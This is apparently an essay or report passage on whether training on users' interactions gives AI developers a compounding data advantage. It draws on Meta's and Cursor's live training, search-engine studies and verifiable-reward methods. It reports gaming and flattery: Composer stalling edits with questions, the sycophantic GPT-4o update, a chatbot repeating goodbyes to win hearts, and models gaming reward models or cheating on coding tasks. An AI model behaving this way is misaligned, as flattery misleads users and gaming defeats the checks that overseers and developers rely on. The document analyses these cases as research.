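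The second was subtler. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalized for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wanted Composer to ask questions when a request was ambiguous, but nothing in the reward ever made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. The team was monitoring the rate of editing and changed the reward; otherwise the rate would have kept falling steeply. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which suits an autocomplete tool but not an agent asked to do a job.

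Meta's version 12 failed differently, after Nie and colleagues trained it hard against a reward model that reflected users' conversations. That model scored the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth did not change. A reward model is reliable only on replies similar to those it learned from, and version 12 had started producing different ones that scored highly but that people disliked. One warning sign was that the reward model for internal conversations scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time.

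Meta responded with a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 followed this rule, but their own figures put version 14 at 68.1%, and it had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 also exceeded the limit and did well. The gap between the two win rates seems to be a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for every other public version. But only one version failed, so there is little evidence for either rule.

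An earlier Meta experiment put a user reaction directly into the reward, an approach Nie and colleagues decided against. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes a reward model trained to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, giving hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in the reward and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

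Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the higher one. The larger increase took the rate from 100 to about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. Scores from a separate helpfulness reward model fell by 4% and 16% respectively. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The most visible change in the replies was a more cheerful tone.

The model had also learned that people give hearts when they say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still continuing the conversation. Both heart-trained versions produced about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, a serious drawback for anyone hoping to use this kind of signal to improve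 technical ability.

Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained for hearts, the average score from Meta's heart-prediction model had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Meta could therefore use the model to check a new version before release, even though training the chatbot heavily to raise that score caused problems.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

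The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes made at once, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable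 answers. OpenAI does not attribute the sycophancy to the ratings alone, and it published no experiment that measures the effect of each change separately.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The model generally did well on the standard tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and the people who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

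The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the A/B tests look good. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

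Cursor's team is more optimistic about live users. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model can cheat a simulated test unnoticed, but that real users with work to do are less forgiving, so every attempt to game the reward turns into a bug report. This is plausible for code that has to run, but much less so when users can't see the fault or enjoy it, as with GPT-4o's flattery or Kongsilp's simulated customers, who thanked an agent that had not changed their booking. For a firm that cares about technical work, live feedback should therefore be most useful where results are easy to check, though a program could often check those results instead.

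### Which conversations companies may use

Companies do not train on everything they log. OpenAI and Google generally train on chats from personal accounts unless the user turns this off, while Anthropic began asking consumers in 2025 whether it could train on theirs. All three generally exclude data sent through business plans and paid APIs unless the customer agrees to share it.

These rules probably reduce the technical value of the data more than its volume. Much of the most demanding engineering and scientific work presumably goes through business accounts, whose users are also experts who can tell a good answer from a bad one. The remaining data leans towards everyday requests, with individual programmers on personal plans the main exception.

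### Effects on technical skill

Of the live experiments, only Meta's included a full set of technical test scores. Nie and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on nearly every version to check that training for engagement had not damaged the model's other abilities. MATH consists of competition problems, GPQA of graduate-level science questions, and MBPP and HumanEval of short programming tasks. The table compares two public versions with Meta's general-purpose Llama of the same size.

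| Benchmark | General Llama, 70B | Version 8 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.0 | 55.4 | 58.7 |
| GPQA | 46.7 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6 | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| HumanEval | 80.5 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| MBPP | 86.0 | 70.0 | 55.8 |

Engagement rose substantially over six months of live training, but mathematics and science scores rose by only two or three points, one programming score stayed the same and the other fell by 14. The chatbot stayed behind the general model on everything except general knowledge. Even the small gains may not come from users, because Meta mixed Llama's original training data into each version to protect these skills. The results show that a company can run a working flywheel for months and gain almost no technical skill from it. User data might still be able to teach technical skills, since improving them was not Meta's goal.

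Live feedback was only part of how Cursor tried to build a better coding model. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases, further pretraining to improve the model's coding knowledge and then large-scale reinforcement learning. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, which are exercises the company generates itself. Some involve deleting a feature from a real codebase that has a large set of tests. The model had begun to solve most of the existing tasks, so Cursor needed harder ones, which more user feedback would not obviously have supplied.

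The clearest case of interaction data entering a general model is Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, the training data included trillions of tokens recording how developers and coding agents work together. Unlike in the live training of Tab and Composer, the model learned from long records of people and agents at work, as well as from any user reactions in them. But training also included science and engineering tasks, research papers and reinforcement learning on difficult problems, and Cursor has not published a comparison with a model trained without the user records.

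A later model's scores give a rough idea of how far such data can take a company. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* compares the model with rivals including Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Grok scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, Cursor's own software engineering benchmark, against 51.8% for Fable, and 37.6% against 57.9% on long terminal tasks. The two were about level on DeepSWE, another software test. Grok led clearly in electrical engineering, by 64.0% to 56.4%, but data from a code editor probably helps little in that subject. Anthropic also has coding users, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of user data. Still, it suggests that an enormous store of developer interactions is not enough to put a company ahead, even in programming.

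Cursor's owners evidently thought it also needed more computing power. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, and the editor has since been renamed Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. When it announced the sale, Cursor (2026) said that it would gain access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips, which would give it the computing power to build stronger models.

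## Do the gains from more users compound or level off?

Meta and Cursor both improved their products by training on data from live users, so a firm can learn from its users. For the flywheel claim to hold, each improvement must also attract enough new users, and the model must learn enough from them, for the firm's lead over its rivals to keep growing. Economists were already studying whether this happens before ChatGPT came out, mostly for search engines.

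### Learning from users and network effects

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) use the term "data-enabled learning" for a firm's improvement of its product with data from its customers. Some of this learning is across users, as when Google Maps uses some drivers' movements to improve everyone's traffic forecast. Some is within a single user, as when a smart thermostat learns when one household likes the heating on, which doesn't improve the product for other households.

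Chatbots can learn across users, by training on everyone's corrections, and within a single user, by saving a memory of that person's chats. Only across-user learning could make a general firm's model better at chemistry for all its customers. Within-user learning mostly makes people slower to leave, because a rival's product would start without that memory.

An ordinary network effect works differently. A social network becomes more valuable with each new member because members want to reach one another, whereas people who use a chatbot have no direct reason to care who else uses it. Writing for policymakers, Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, give four reasons why an advantage based on data is usually weaker:

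- A rival can buy data or write better algorithms, but can match a social network only by attracting its members.
- The learning often runs out after a fairly small number of customers. In speech recognition, better AI and public datasets have removed most of the value of having one's own customers' data.
- Customers tend to compare products as they are now, and don't join the market leader in the expectation that other people's data will improve it.
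- The firm has to keep collecting, cleaning and processing the data, whereas members of a network create value for each other without its help.

An exception is a product that uses each person's data to improve both for everyone and for that person. People choosing such a product have a reason to pick the one they expect others to pick, because it will be hard to leave later and they want it to keep improving. Hagiu and Wright think Google's search engine probably benefits from this, even though switching to Bing is free. A chatbot with memory could too.

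Their formal model has two firms competing for the same customers, period after period. To a customer, firm *i*'s product is worth

*sᵢ* + *fᵢ*(*Nᵢ*)

where *sᵢ* is its value without any customer data, *Nᵢ* is the number of periods in which the firm has already won the customers, and *fᵢ* is its learning curve, which rises to a maximum and then stays flat. Winning one period improves the product for the next, so a firm that wins once goes on winning. But the winner need not be the firm that starts with more data. In the basic version of the model, the market goes to whichever product will create more value in total, with future value discounted.

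In an invented example, the incumbent's product is worth 10 per period and can no longer improve. A newcomer's product would be worth 0 in its first period, 4 in its second, 8 in its third and 12 from then on. If the firms value each period at 95% of the one before, the newcomer's product is worth about 217 in total and the incumbent's 200, so the newcomer wins by selling below cost until it has caught up. If they value each period at only 90% of the one before, the newcomer's total is about 98 and the incumbent's is 100, so the incumbent keeps the market.

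That is encouraging for a start-up with its own chatbot and patient investors, but less so for a restricted firm, which doesn't compete for the general firm's customers and so can't spend money to win them and learn from their data. A restricted firm would have to rely on bought data and better algorithms.

A gloomier model, by Prüfer and Schottmüller, assumes that user data makes further innovation cheaper. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, summarise the argument. If a small firm invests heavily and brings out a better product, the dominant firm can imitate it quickly and at lower cost. Investors foresee this and don't fund the small firm, so the dominant firm faces no serious challenge and has little reason to innovate either. The market then tips towards one firm. Whether this happens in practice depends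 largely on how long extra data stays useful.

### Diminishing returns

Learning curves usually flatten as data accumulates. As an illustration, suppose that after *n* useful interactions a model's error rate is

error = floor + *n*^(−0.3)

The floor stands for mistakes that no amount of this kind of data would fix. The rest of the error shrinks as *n* grows. The table shows the effect of a tenfold data lead at three scales.

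| Interactions (smaller firm / larger firm) | Error above the floor (smaller / larger) | Larger firm's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 10,000 | 12.6% / 6.3% | 6.3 points |
| 100,000 / 1 million | 3.2% / 1.6% | 1.6 points |
| 100 million / 1 billion | 0.4% / 0.2% | 0.2 points |

Ten times the data halves the removable error at every scale, but a large firm has very little removable error left, so its absolute gain is small. A lead of 0.2 points is negligible for most purposes.

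Long tasks can be an exception. If an agent has to get 1,000 steps in a row right and the error floor is zero, cutting its error rate from 0.4% to 0.2% per step raises its chance of finishing from about 2% to about 14%. But if the floor is even 1% per step, neither firm's agent has any real chance of finishing, and the larger firm's extra data makes almost no difference. Improving the agent then requires lowering the floor, which takes a better method or a different kind of data.

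The curve also assumes that old data stays useful. Meta's reward models went out of date within weeks, which suggests that for some purposes *n* should count only recent interactions, not everything a firm has logged. A firm that depends on fresh data stays lower on the curve, where a lead is worth more, but it can't build up an unbeatable stock of data by starting early.

### Calculating the loop gain

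Loop gain depends on how strongly quality responds to data and how strongly use responds to quality. Economists measure such responses as elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity for each 1% change in another. Let *a* be the elasticity of quality with respect to data and *b* the elasticity of use with respect to quality, and assume data grows in proportion to use.

A firm with 10% more users than its rival then has 10% more data. Its quality is higher by 10*a*%, which raises use by a further 10*ab*%. So the loop gain is

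*g* = *a* × *b*

As long as *g* is below one, the lead levels off at its original size divided by 1 − *g*. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 2, the gain *g* is 0.2 and the multiplier is 1.25, so a 10% lead grows to 12.5%. A gain of 0.9 would multiply the lead by ten.

The error curve shows why the gain is unlikely to stay above one. If quality means the share of correct answers, and the error floor is zero, *a* is about 0.043 at 1,000 interactions and 0.0012 at 100 million. For the loop to sustain itself, a 1% improvement in quality would have to raise use by 23% at the smaller scale and by more than 800% at the larger. A flywheel might therefore speed up when a product is new and slow down later.

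There are two objections to this conclusion. First, people may judge a product by how often it fails rather than how often it succeeds, in which case halving the errors could attract as many new users at a billion interactions as at a thousand. The gain would then last until the floor accounted for most of the remaining errors. Second, people may be extremely sensitive to small differences. Klein and colleagues point out that when every search engine is free, there is little reason to use any but the best, so a moderate difference in quality could produce a drastic difference in market share. People may not switch between AI assistants that readily, however, and the published accounts from Meta and Cursor don't give enough information to calculate a loop gain for either company.

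### What search engines learn from clicks

Search is the best-studied data loop, partly because clicks are a clear signal and easy to count. Researchers often measure quality by the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks on a given result.

*Learning from Data and Network Effects* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2020) found that Yahoo's results for a keyword improved as more users searched for it, and improved faster when Yahoo had longer search histories for those users. A search engine with long user histories could therefore learn faster than an equally efficient rival with just as many users but shorter histories. The data were observational, so differences between the keywords may explain some of the pattern.

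He, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Effects in Web Search*, got closer to an experiment by following queries that had not appeared before in the logs of two major search engines. For queries that went on to collect 1,000 to 2,000 clicks within a year, ranking quality improved by about 2–3%, and the engines learned faster when they had less data. The engines improved mostly by moving the most relevant existing pages to the top, not because better pages had appeared on the web. They also learned indirectly, by linking a new query to older ones through the pages that people clicked on.

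A gain of 2–3% from the first thousand or so clicks looks too small to support a monopoly, but it was measured on queries that became moderately popular, which most queries never do.

That is why the experiment by Klein and colleagues is useful. In April 2020, Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, ran 5,000 queries, keeping its algorithm fixed while varying the amount of click data from all it had down to 0.1%. Human raters judged the results for about 500 of these queries without knowing which search engine produced them. The table groups the queries by popularity.

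| Queries | Average searches per week | Share of traffic | Effect of more data on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Levels off at about a fifth of Cliqz's data |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Levels off at about a fifth |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Levels off at about a fifth |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Still rising with all of the data |
| Least popular 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Still rising with all of the data |

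For popular queries, Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, they were clearly worse than both Google's and Bing's. Returns to data diminish separately for each query, so more data can stop improving an engine's results for "weather" and still help a lot with most of what people type. These results are the best evidence in the search literature that a data lead can stay valuable at a large scale.

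Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, because an engine that really had less data would also have noisier counts and a less well-tuned algorithm. But their way of removing data probably exaggerates the effect for rare queries. Cliqz multiplied each click count by the share of data it was keeping and rounded down, so a page with a single recorded click lost it as soon as Cliqz removed any data. An engine that really had half the data would still have about half of those single clicks. The experiment also can't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with Google's data.

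Cliqz's browser and Firefox extension anonymously recorded what people searched for and clicked on in any search engine, including Google. This let a small firm learn from how people used its competitors' products, the kind of workaround Hagiu and Wright have in mind. It wasn't enough to save the company, which announced its closure shortly after the experiment.

A larger experiment tested the effect of losing access to a leader's data. A Chinese technology company had been combining search suggestions from the leading search engine with its own. *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2024) reports a trial, run with the company on more than 2.3 million users, in which a random group received only the company's own suggestions for 108 days. Clicks on suggestions fell by 4.6% on average. The fall was 8–9% in the first three weeks but only about 4% in the last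 few weeks, and it was smaller for queries on which the company had more of its own data. Using the leader's suggestions had apparently slowed the company's own learning.

So the company made up about half of the disadvantage within four months. It could do so because it had data from around 100 million monthly users of its search suggestions, which a firm with no users in the same field would have lacked.

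Lei and colleagues also estimate that a 10% rise in clicks on suggestions leads to a 1.85% rise in clicks on the top search result, an elasticity of 0.185. The estimate shows that much of an advantage can disappear between one stage of a product and the next. It does not measure a loop gain, because both clicks belong to the same search and we would also need to know whether better results made people search more.

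### Data and money in the Google case

A US federal court has ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and has since ordered it to share some user data with rivals. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes a later document from the case that describes the flywheel in five steps. More user data improves search quality, which attracts more users and makes each search more profitable. That attracts advertisers, who bring in revenue that pays for investment and more traffic. According to the same document, Google uses user data in every step of the search process.

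This strongly supports the existence of a flywheel in search, but it combines the data loop with the revenue loop. Google spends part of its revenue on traffic acquisition costs, payments to other companies that send it searches. Its exclusive deals with Apple and others to make it the default search engine were central to the ruling. So some of the users who supply Google's data came because Google paid for the default position, and would have come even if its results had been no better than Bing's.

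For this reason, Google's search market share of over 90% in many countries doesn't show how much the gains from data alone compound. Lei and colleagues cite work by Allcott and others suggesting that policies on default settings might change the market more than access to data would.

### How language models differ from search engines

The most important similarity is that people ask chatbots many things that hardly anyone else asks. A firm with more users will see more of these rare requests and more of its model's unusual failures. Tastes and topics also change, as Meta found, so a steady supply of recent conversations has some lasting value.

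But a rare request is less of a problem for a language model than for Cliqz. When Cliqz had few or no recorded clicks for a query, it had to rely mostly on its web index and the clicks for similar queries. A language model can often answer a question that nobody has asked before, because it has learned general patterns from a great deal of text. Training on one differential equation helps it solve others. The indirect learning that He and colleagues found in search is a limited version of this. There are therefore far more rare prompts than rare skills, and the 74% figure for search traffic shouldn't be applied to chatbots.

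Search engines and chatbots also get different signals from their users. A click on a search result usually identifies a page the user thought would help, which the engine can then show to the next person. A complaint to a chatbot seldom contains the right answer, and Liu and colleagues found that training on complaints can make a model worse.

A search engine also cannot easily generate the data it lacks, because only users know what they meant by an ambiguous query. But for much technical work, a developer can write new problems and have a program check the answers. When Cursor's model began to solve most of its existing programming tasks, the company generated harder ones. In speech recognition, public data and better algorithms made customers' recordings much less valuable, and that history may be a better guide to technical AI than the history of search.

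*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a Mercatus Center policy paper from March 2025, argues against worrying about data because developers can buy training data or get it free, and because technology companies with vast numbers of users still face stiff competition in generative AI. This is reasonable evidence against a quick monopoly, but weaker evidence about interaction data, because most of the training data a developer can buy or download is of other kinds.

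### Agents that learn on the job

The strongest case for compounding concerns AI systems that learn much more from their work than current ones do. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, made this case in a June 2025 essay. He complained that language models don't improve with practice as an employee does. A user can correct a model during a session, but the model doesn't retain the lesson after the session ends. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving written instructions for the next.

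If developers solved this problem, Patel argued, copies of one model would do different jobs across the economy and, unlike human workers, could pool what they learned. One AI would in effect be learning every job at once, and might become superintelligent without any further advance in algorithms. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job on the spot as well as a person does.

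This would raise both parts of the loop gain. Each interaction would teach the model more, and an agent that had learned a job would attract far more paying work than one that had not. Better agents would also get new kinds of work. A model that has learned all it can from bookkeeping might become good enough for customers to give it their tax disputes, where it has little experience and would learn a lot from each early case. As long as new jobs keep opening up, the firm keeps returning to the steep part of the learning curve.

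Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed hold a view that supports this. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an October 2026 podcast page, describes their "big world hypothesis" that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep updating what it knows. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, invented practice problems can't fully replace experience. They have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

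Patel himself doubts that the first firm to make progress would dominate the market. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, published six months after the first essay, Patel (2025) predicted that continual learning would arrive gradually, in partial versions that rivals could study and copy. He also expected diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth would probably learn little of importance that the others had not. He suggested that the gains might follow a power law in the number of copies at work, the same family of curves as in the error example above.

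His third reason was that earlier supposed flywheels, including user engagement on chat, had done very little to reduce competition between AI companies. That is true of the leading firms, but all of them have users. Their close competition shows that none has turned its data into a lasting lead over the others, but it is much weaker evidence about a firm with no public users.

In a reply to the June essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said models were still worse than people at judging reliably whether they had done something well and at learning from each example. Kongsilp's simulations, in which models that graded their own work soon declined, illustrate the first weakness. The second matters for the flywheel claim because a firm with thousands of copies at work has a big advantage when a model needs thousands of examples to learn a job. A model that learned as efficiently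 as a person could pick up the job from a single placement, which a small firm could arrange. Solving continual learning might therefore make a large user base less important.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) still describes deployed models as gaining nothing from their interactions, although Cursor's frequent updates are an exception. The paper proposes a way to train models on the text that agents receive from their environment, such as error messages.

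In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a model a shared memory without changing its weights. Their agents served simulated bank customers and had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. Each agent attempted the same 97 tasks four times and wrote short rules for itself after each attempt. When the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, Mistral Large's success rate was 1.6 times that of the same model without the memory. When it also saw the correct actions after a failure, its success rate rose to 2.6 times the no-memory rate, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved before. With the same corrections, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

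These are large gains from very little data, but the agents were repeating tasks whose correct solutions they had sometimes already seen. Real banks do get the same problems repeatedly, so the result is useful to them. But it doesn't show that the agents got better at new problems, which Patel's argument depends on. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system.

Their other experiment suggests that a lead built this way may be hard to keep. Mistral Large gained 22.4 percentage points from reading the memory that Claude had built, and Claude gained 6.6 points from Mistral's. If the bank keeps the memory, it can change suppliers and retain much of what its agents have learned. Transfers don't always work so well, though, and Tablan and colleagues cite earlier research in which one model's memory made another perform worse than it did with no memory.

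Robots provide a more direct test of pooled learning. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) compares two ways of training a shared control policy on data from up to 96 robots. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so a larger fleet meant more data. With HG-DAgger, a method in which people step in to correct the robot's actions, performance rose at first as the fleet grew, then levelled off on phone charging and phone packaging and fell on stool assembly. With the paper's own method, FERT, success generally kept rising with fleet size on all five tasks. Ninety-six robots are too few to show where those gains would end, and the experiment did not test whether better robots would attract more customers. But FERT needed only a yes-or-no label for whether each task had succeeded, which a firm that makes assembly robots can collect without running a chatbot.

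## Would a firm limited to technical AI miss this data?

FERT trained on labels that recorded only whether a robot had finished its task, and much of today's training in mathematics, science and programming uses the same kind of signal. This is a problem for the third link of the flywheel claim, that what a general firm learns from everyday users makes its models better at technical work. A restricted firm is at a disadvantage only if users teach a model something technical that the firm can't get another way at a reasonable price.

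### Where technical skill comes from

Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to use that knowledge on hard problems. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful and honest. A program can usually score a model's work on the technical tasks.

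In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a formal proof, and algebra software can tell whether two expressions are equal. In programming, the developer runs the model's code against tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists formal logic, database lookups for factual questions, and games, where the score is a win or a loss.

Scientific answers are often partly right, so rewards for them need more design work. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes such rewards for a model that reads scientific data. The score for a numerical answer depends on the size of its error. A proposed molecule scores well if it is chemically equivalent to the target or has a similar structure, with partial credit on some tasks. When the target comes from a laboratory, one measurement can be used to score any number of attempts. New questions may need new measurements,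 but these would come from a laboratory rather than a chatbot's users.

Some scientific questions are harder to check this way. *Sci-CoE* (2026) notes that exact answers and tests are far less direct when someone has to judge what the reasoning means. It instead has a model write an explicit plan for checking the answer, which a second, fixed model then applies. This is less reliable than a proof checker, but it doesn't involve users.

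For longer jobs, developers build environments where the model can act, such as a copy of a code repository, a simulated spreadsheet program or a cloned website. Each task in an environment has instructions and a grader that scores the result. Developers hire subject specialists to write many of these tasks.

### Training on checkable answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains the best-known demonstration of how far such rewards can go. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, took a pretrained model and trained it on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, a program scored them, and the training method compared each answer with the rest of its group:

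advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, and the rest earn 0. (This leaves out the reward DeepSeek also gave for correct formatting.) The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

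The model trained on more than 5 million of its own answers over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote among several attempts. It also began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps, although nobody had shown it how. DeepSeek kept reward models out of this training because it had seen models learn to game them.

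This model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was unpleasant to use because it mixed English and Chinese in the same solution and was poor at general writing. To make the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added examples of readable reasoning and a reward model for helpfulness. The reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers to non-reasoning questions. Some of the questions came from users who had agreed to share their data, and another DeepSeek model decided which answer in each pair was better. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because with longer use the model learned to raise its reward without giving better answers. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for sticking to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's scores.

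The experiment is nearly two years old, and the best models passed those scores long ago. It is still useful because users contributed so little to the result. Pretraining used an enormous amount of human writing, but a restricted firm under the milder rule could use the same text.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested the third link more directly. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on competition mathematics, using a program to check its final answers. They trained another on open-ended chat requests, using a reward model trained on human preferences to score its replies. The table gives the results in per cent.

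| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | AIME (harder mathematics) | GPQA (science) | HumanEval (programming) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, scored by a program | 79.8 | 14.3 | 43.4 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

Training on what people like in a chat reply improved technical skill, so the third link has some support. But the copy trained on mathematics improved about as much, and its programming score rose by 24 points even though its prompts contained almost no programming. Because such different training produced similar gains, both kinds probably brought out abilities the model already had from pretraining. Human preferences made a large difference only in conversation.

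Only chat training raised the science score (GPQA), but this apparent exception may well be noise. When Yin and colleagues repeated the chat training run with two smaller reward models, the GPQA scores were 41.9 and 42.9, slightly below the untrained model's.

Technical gains from chat data also levelled off quickly. The model scored 76.4 on MATH500 with 1,000 chat prompts and 79.2 with 5,000, and its programming score had peaked by 1,000. Its AlpacaEval win rate, however, rose from 34.8% to 61.2% over the same range. The runs with fewer prompts also had fewer training steps, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of more training. Still, it suggests that a general firm's millions of extra conversations would mostly improve its models' conversation rather than their technical skills.

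None of this chat data came from a live product, either. The prompts were a sample from a public collection, and the reward model is free to download. The study was limited to small models and single short answers, and it did not test agents that work for hours. Frontier models might learn something technical from users that models this small can't.

Kartik Hosanagar, a Wharton professor who advises companies to build data flywheels, argues that the most powerful kind needs no users. In a talk summarised by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, he described a system that produces an answer, checks it automatically and learns from the result, and he credited this loop with the rapid progress of AI coding tools. If he is right, a firm restricted to technical work can have its own flywheel in the subjects it cares about, limited by its computing power and supply of good problems.

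Developers can partly automate the supply of problems. In *SCALECUA* (2026), a system for training agents to operate a computer, software generated more than 24,000 candidate tasks and kept nearly 3,000 that passed every filter. The remaining tasks covered ten kinds of everyday computer use and six scientific fields. Adding one group of the generated tasks to the training raised the agent's score on OSWorld, a standard test of computer use, from 64.6% to 68.7%. Most candidates were discarded, but generating a task that fails the filters costs a developer far less than building a product that fails.

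### What the tests leave out

The case for user data is stronger when the work is messier than a competition problem. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a nightly data-processing job. The agent holds all the data in memory, and every test passes. The engineer rejects the change because two other jobs on the same machine need the memory. No test covered this because nobody had thought of it until it went wrong.

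Programmers who build training tasks run into this problem regularly. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that sell training environments. One researcher said that many solutions may pass the tests, but some make "better trade-offs in terms of your engineering design decisions". A grader that only runs the tests can't tell these solutions apart. *What Broke & Why*, which strongly favours automatic scoring, calls such rewards hard to game only when what is scored is the same as the goal.

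Research is harder still. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, finds that the difficulty of verifying what an agent did often limits training more than a lack of raw capability does. An experiment can run without errors and produce a tidy graph but still answer a question that doesn't matter to the field.

The reactions of people who use the work would help with all this. But the engineer in the example could object usefully because she knew about the other two jobs. Most users of a public chatbot lack that kind of knowledge when the subject is technical, and a model can learn the wrong lesson from the sincere reaction of someone who can't judge the work, as happened in Kongsilp's simulations. A technical firm would therefore miss the judgement of a fairly small number of skilled people. It can get some of that from its own staff, and some through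 partnerships like the one that Barber and Denain mention between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists.

### Buying experts and environments

A restricted firm can also pay for that judgement. Most of the people Barber and Denain asked about prices said a training task costs between $200 and $2,000, with rare and complex software tasks reaching $20,000. At the usual prices, 10,000 tasks would cost between $2 million and $20 million, which is a lot for a start-up but little for a company that trains frontier models. The training itself costs more. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing power per task, so a developer that buys poor tasks to save money can waste more on computing than it saves.

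Environments also vary widely in price. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor and AI research firm, more than 35 companies sell them, a cloned website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. They also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic has many users, and it would be unlikely to consider spending this much if they already supplied what it needed.

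Sellers charge four to five times as much for exclusive rights, so they evidently expect to sell many tasks to several developers. This helps a restricted firm because it can buy the same tasks as its larger rivals, whereas no firm can buy a rival's chat logs this way.

Quality is the weak point. The founder of a company that sells environments told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them, and a researcher at an AI developer worried that contractors might be handing the work to a language model. Many cloned websites are too buggy to be useful. Models also cheat, for instance by looking up later versions of the code they are supposed to fix, and stopping them takes many rounds of checking. Difficulty also matters, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3% to begin with, and one suggested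 retiring tasks once the rate reaches around 70%.

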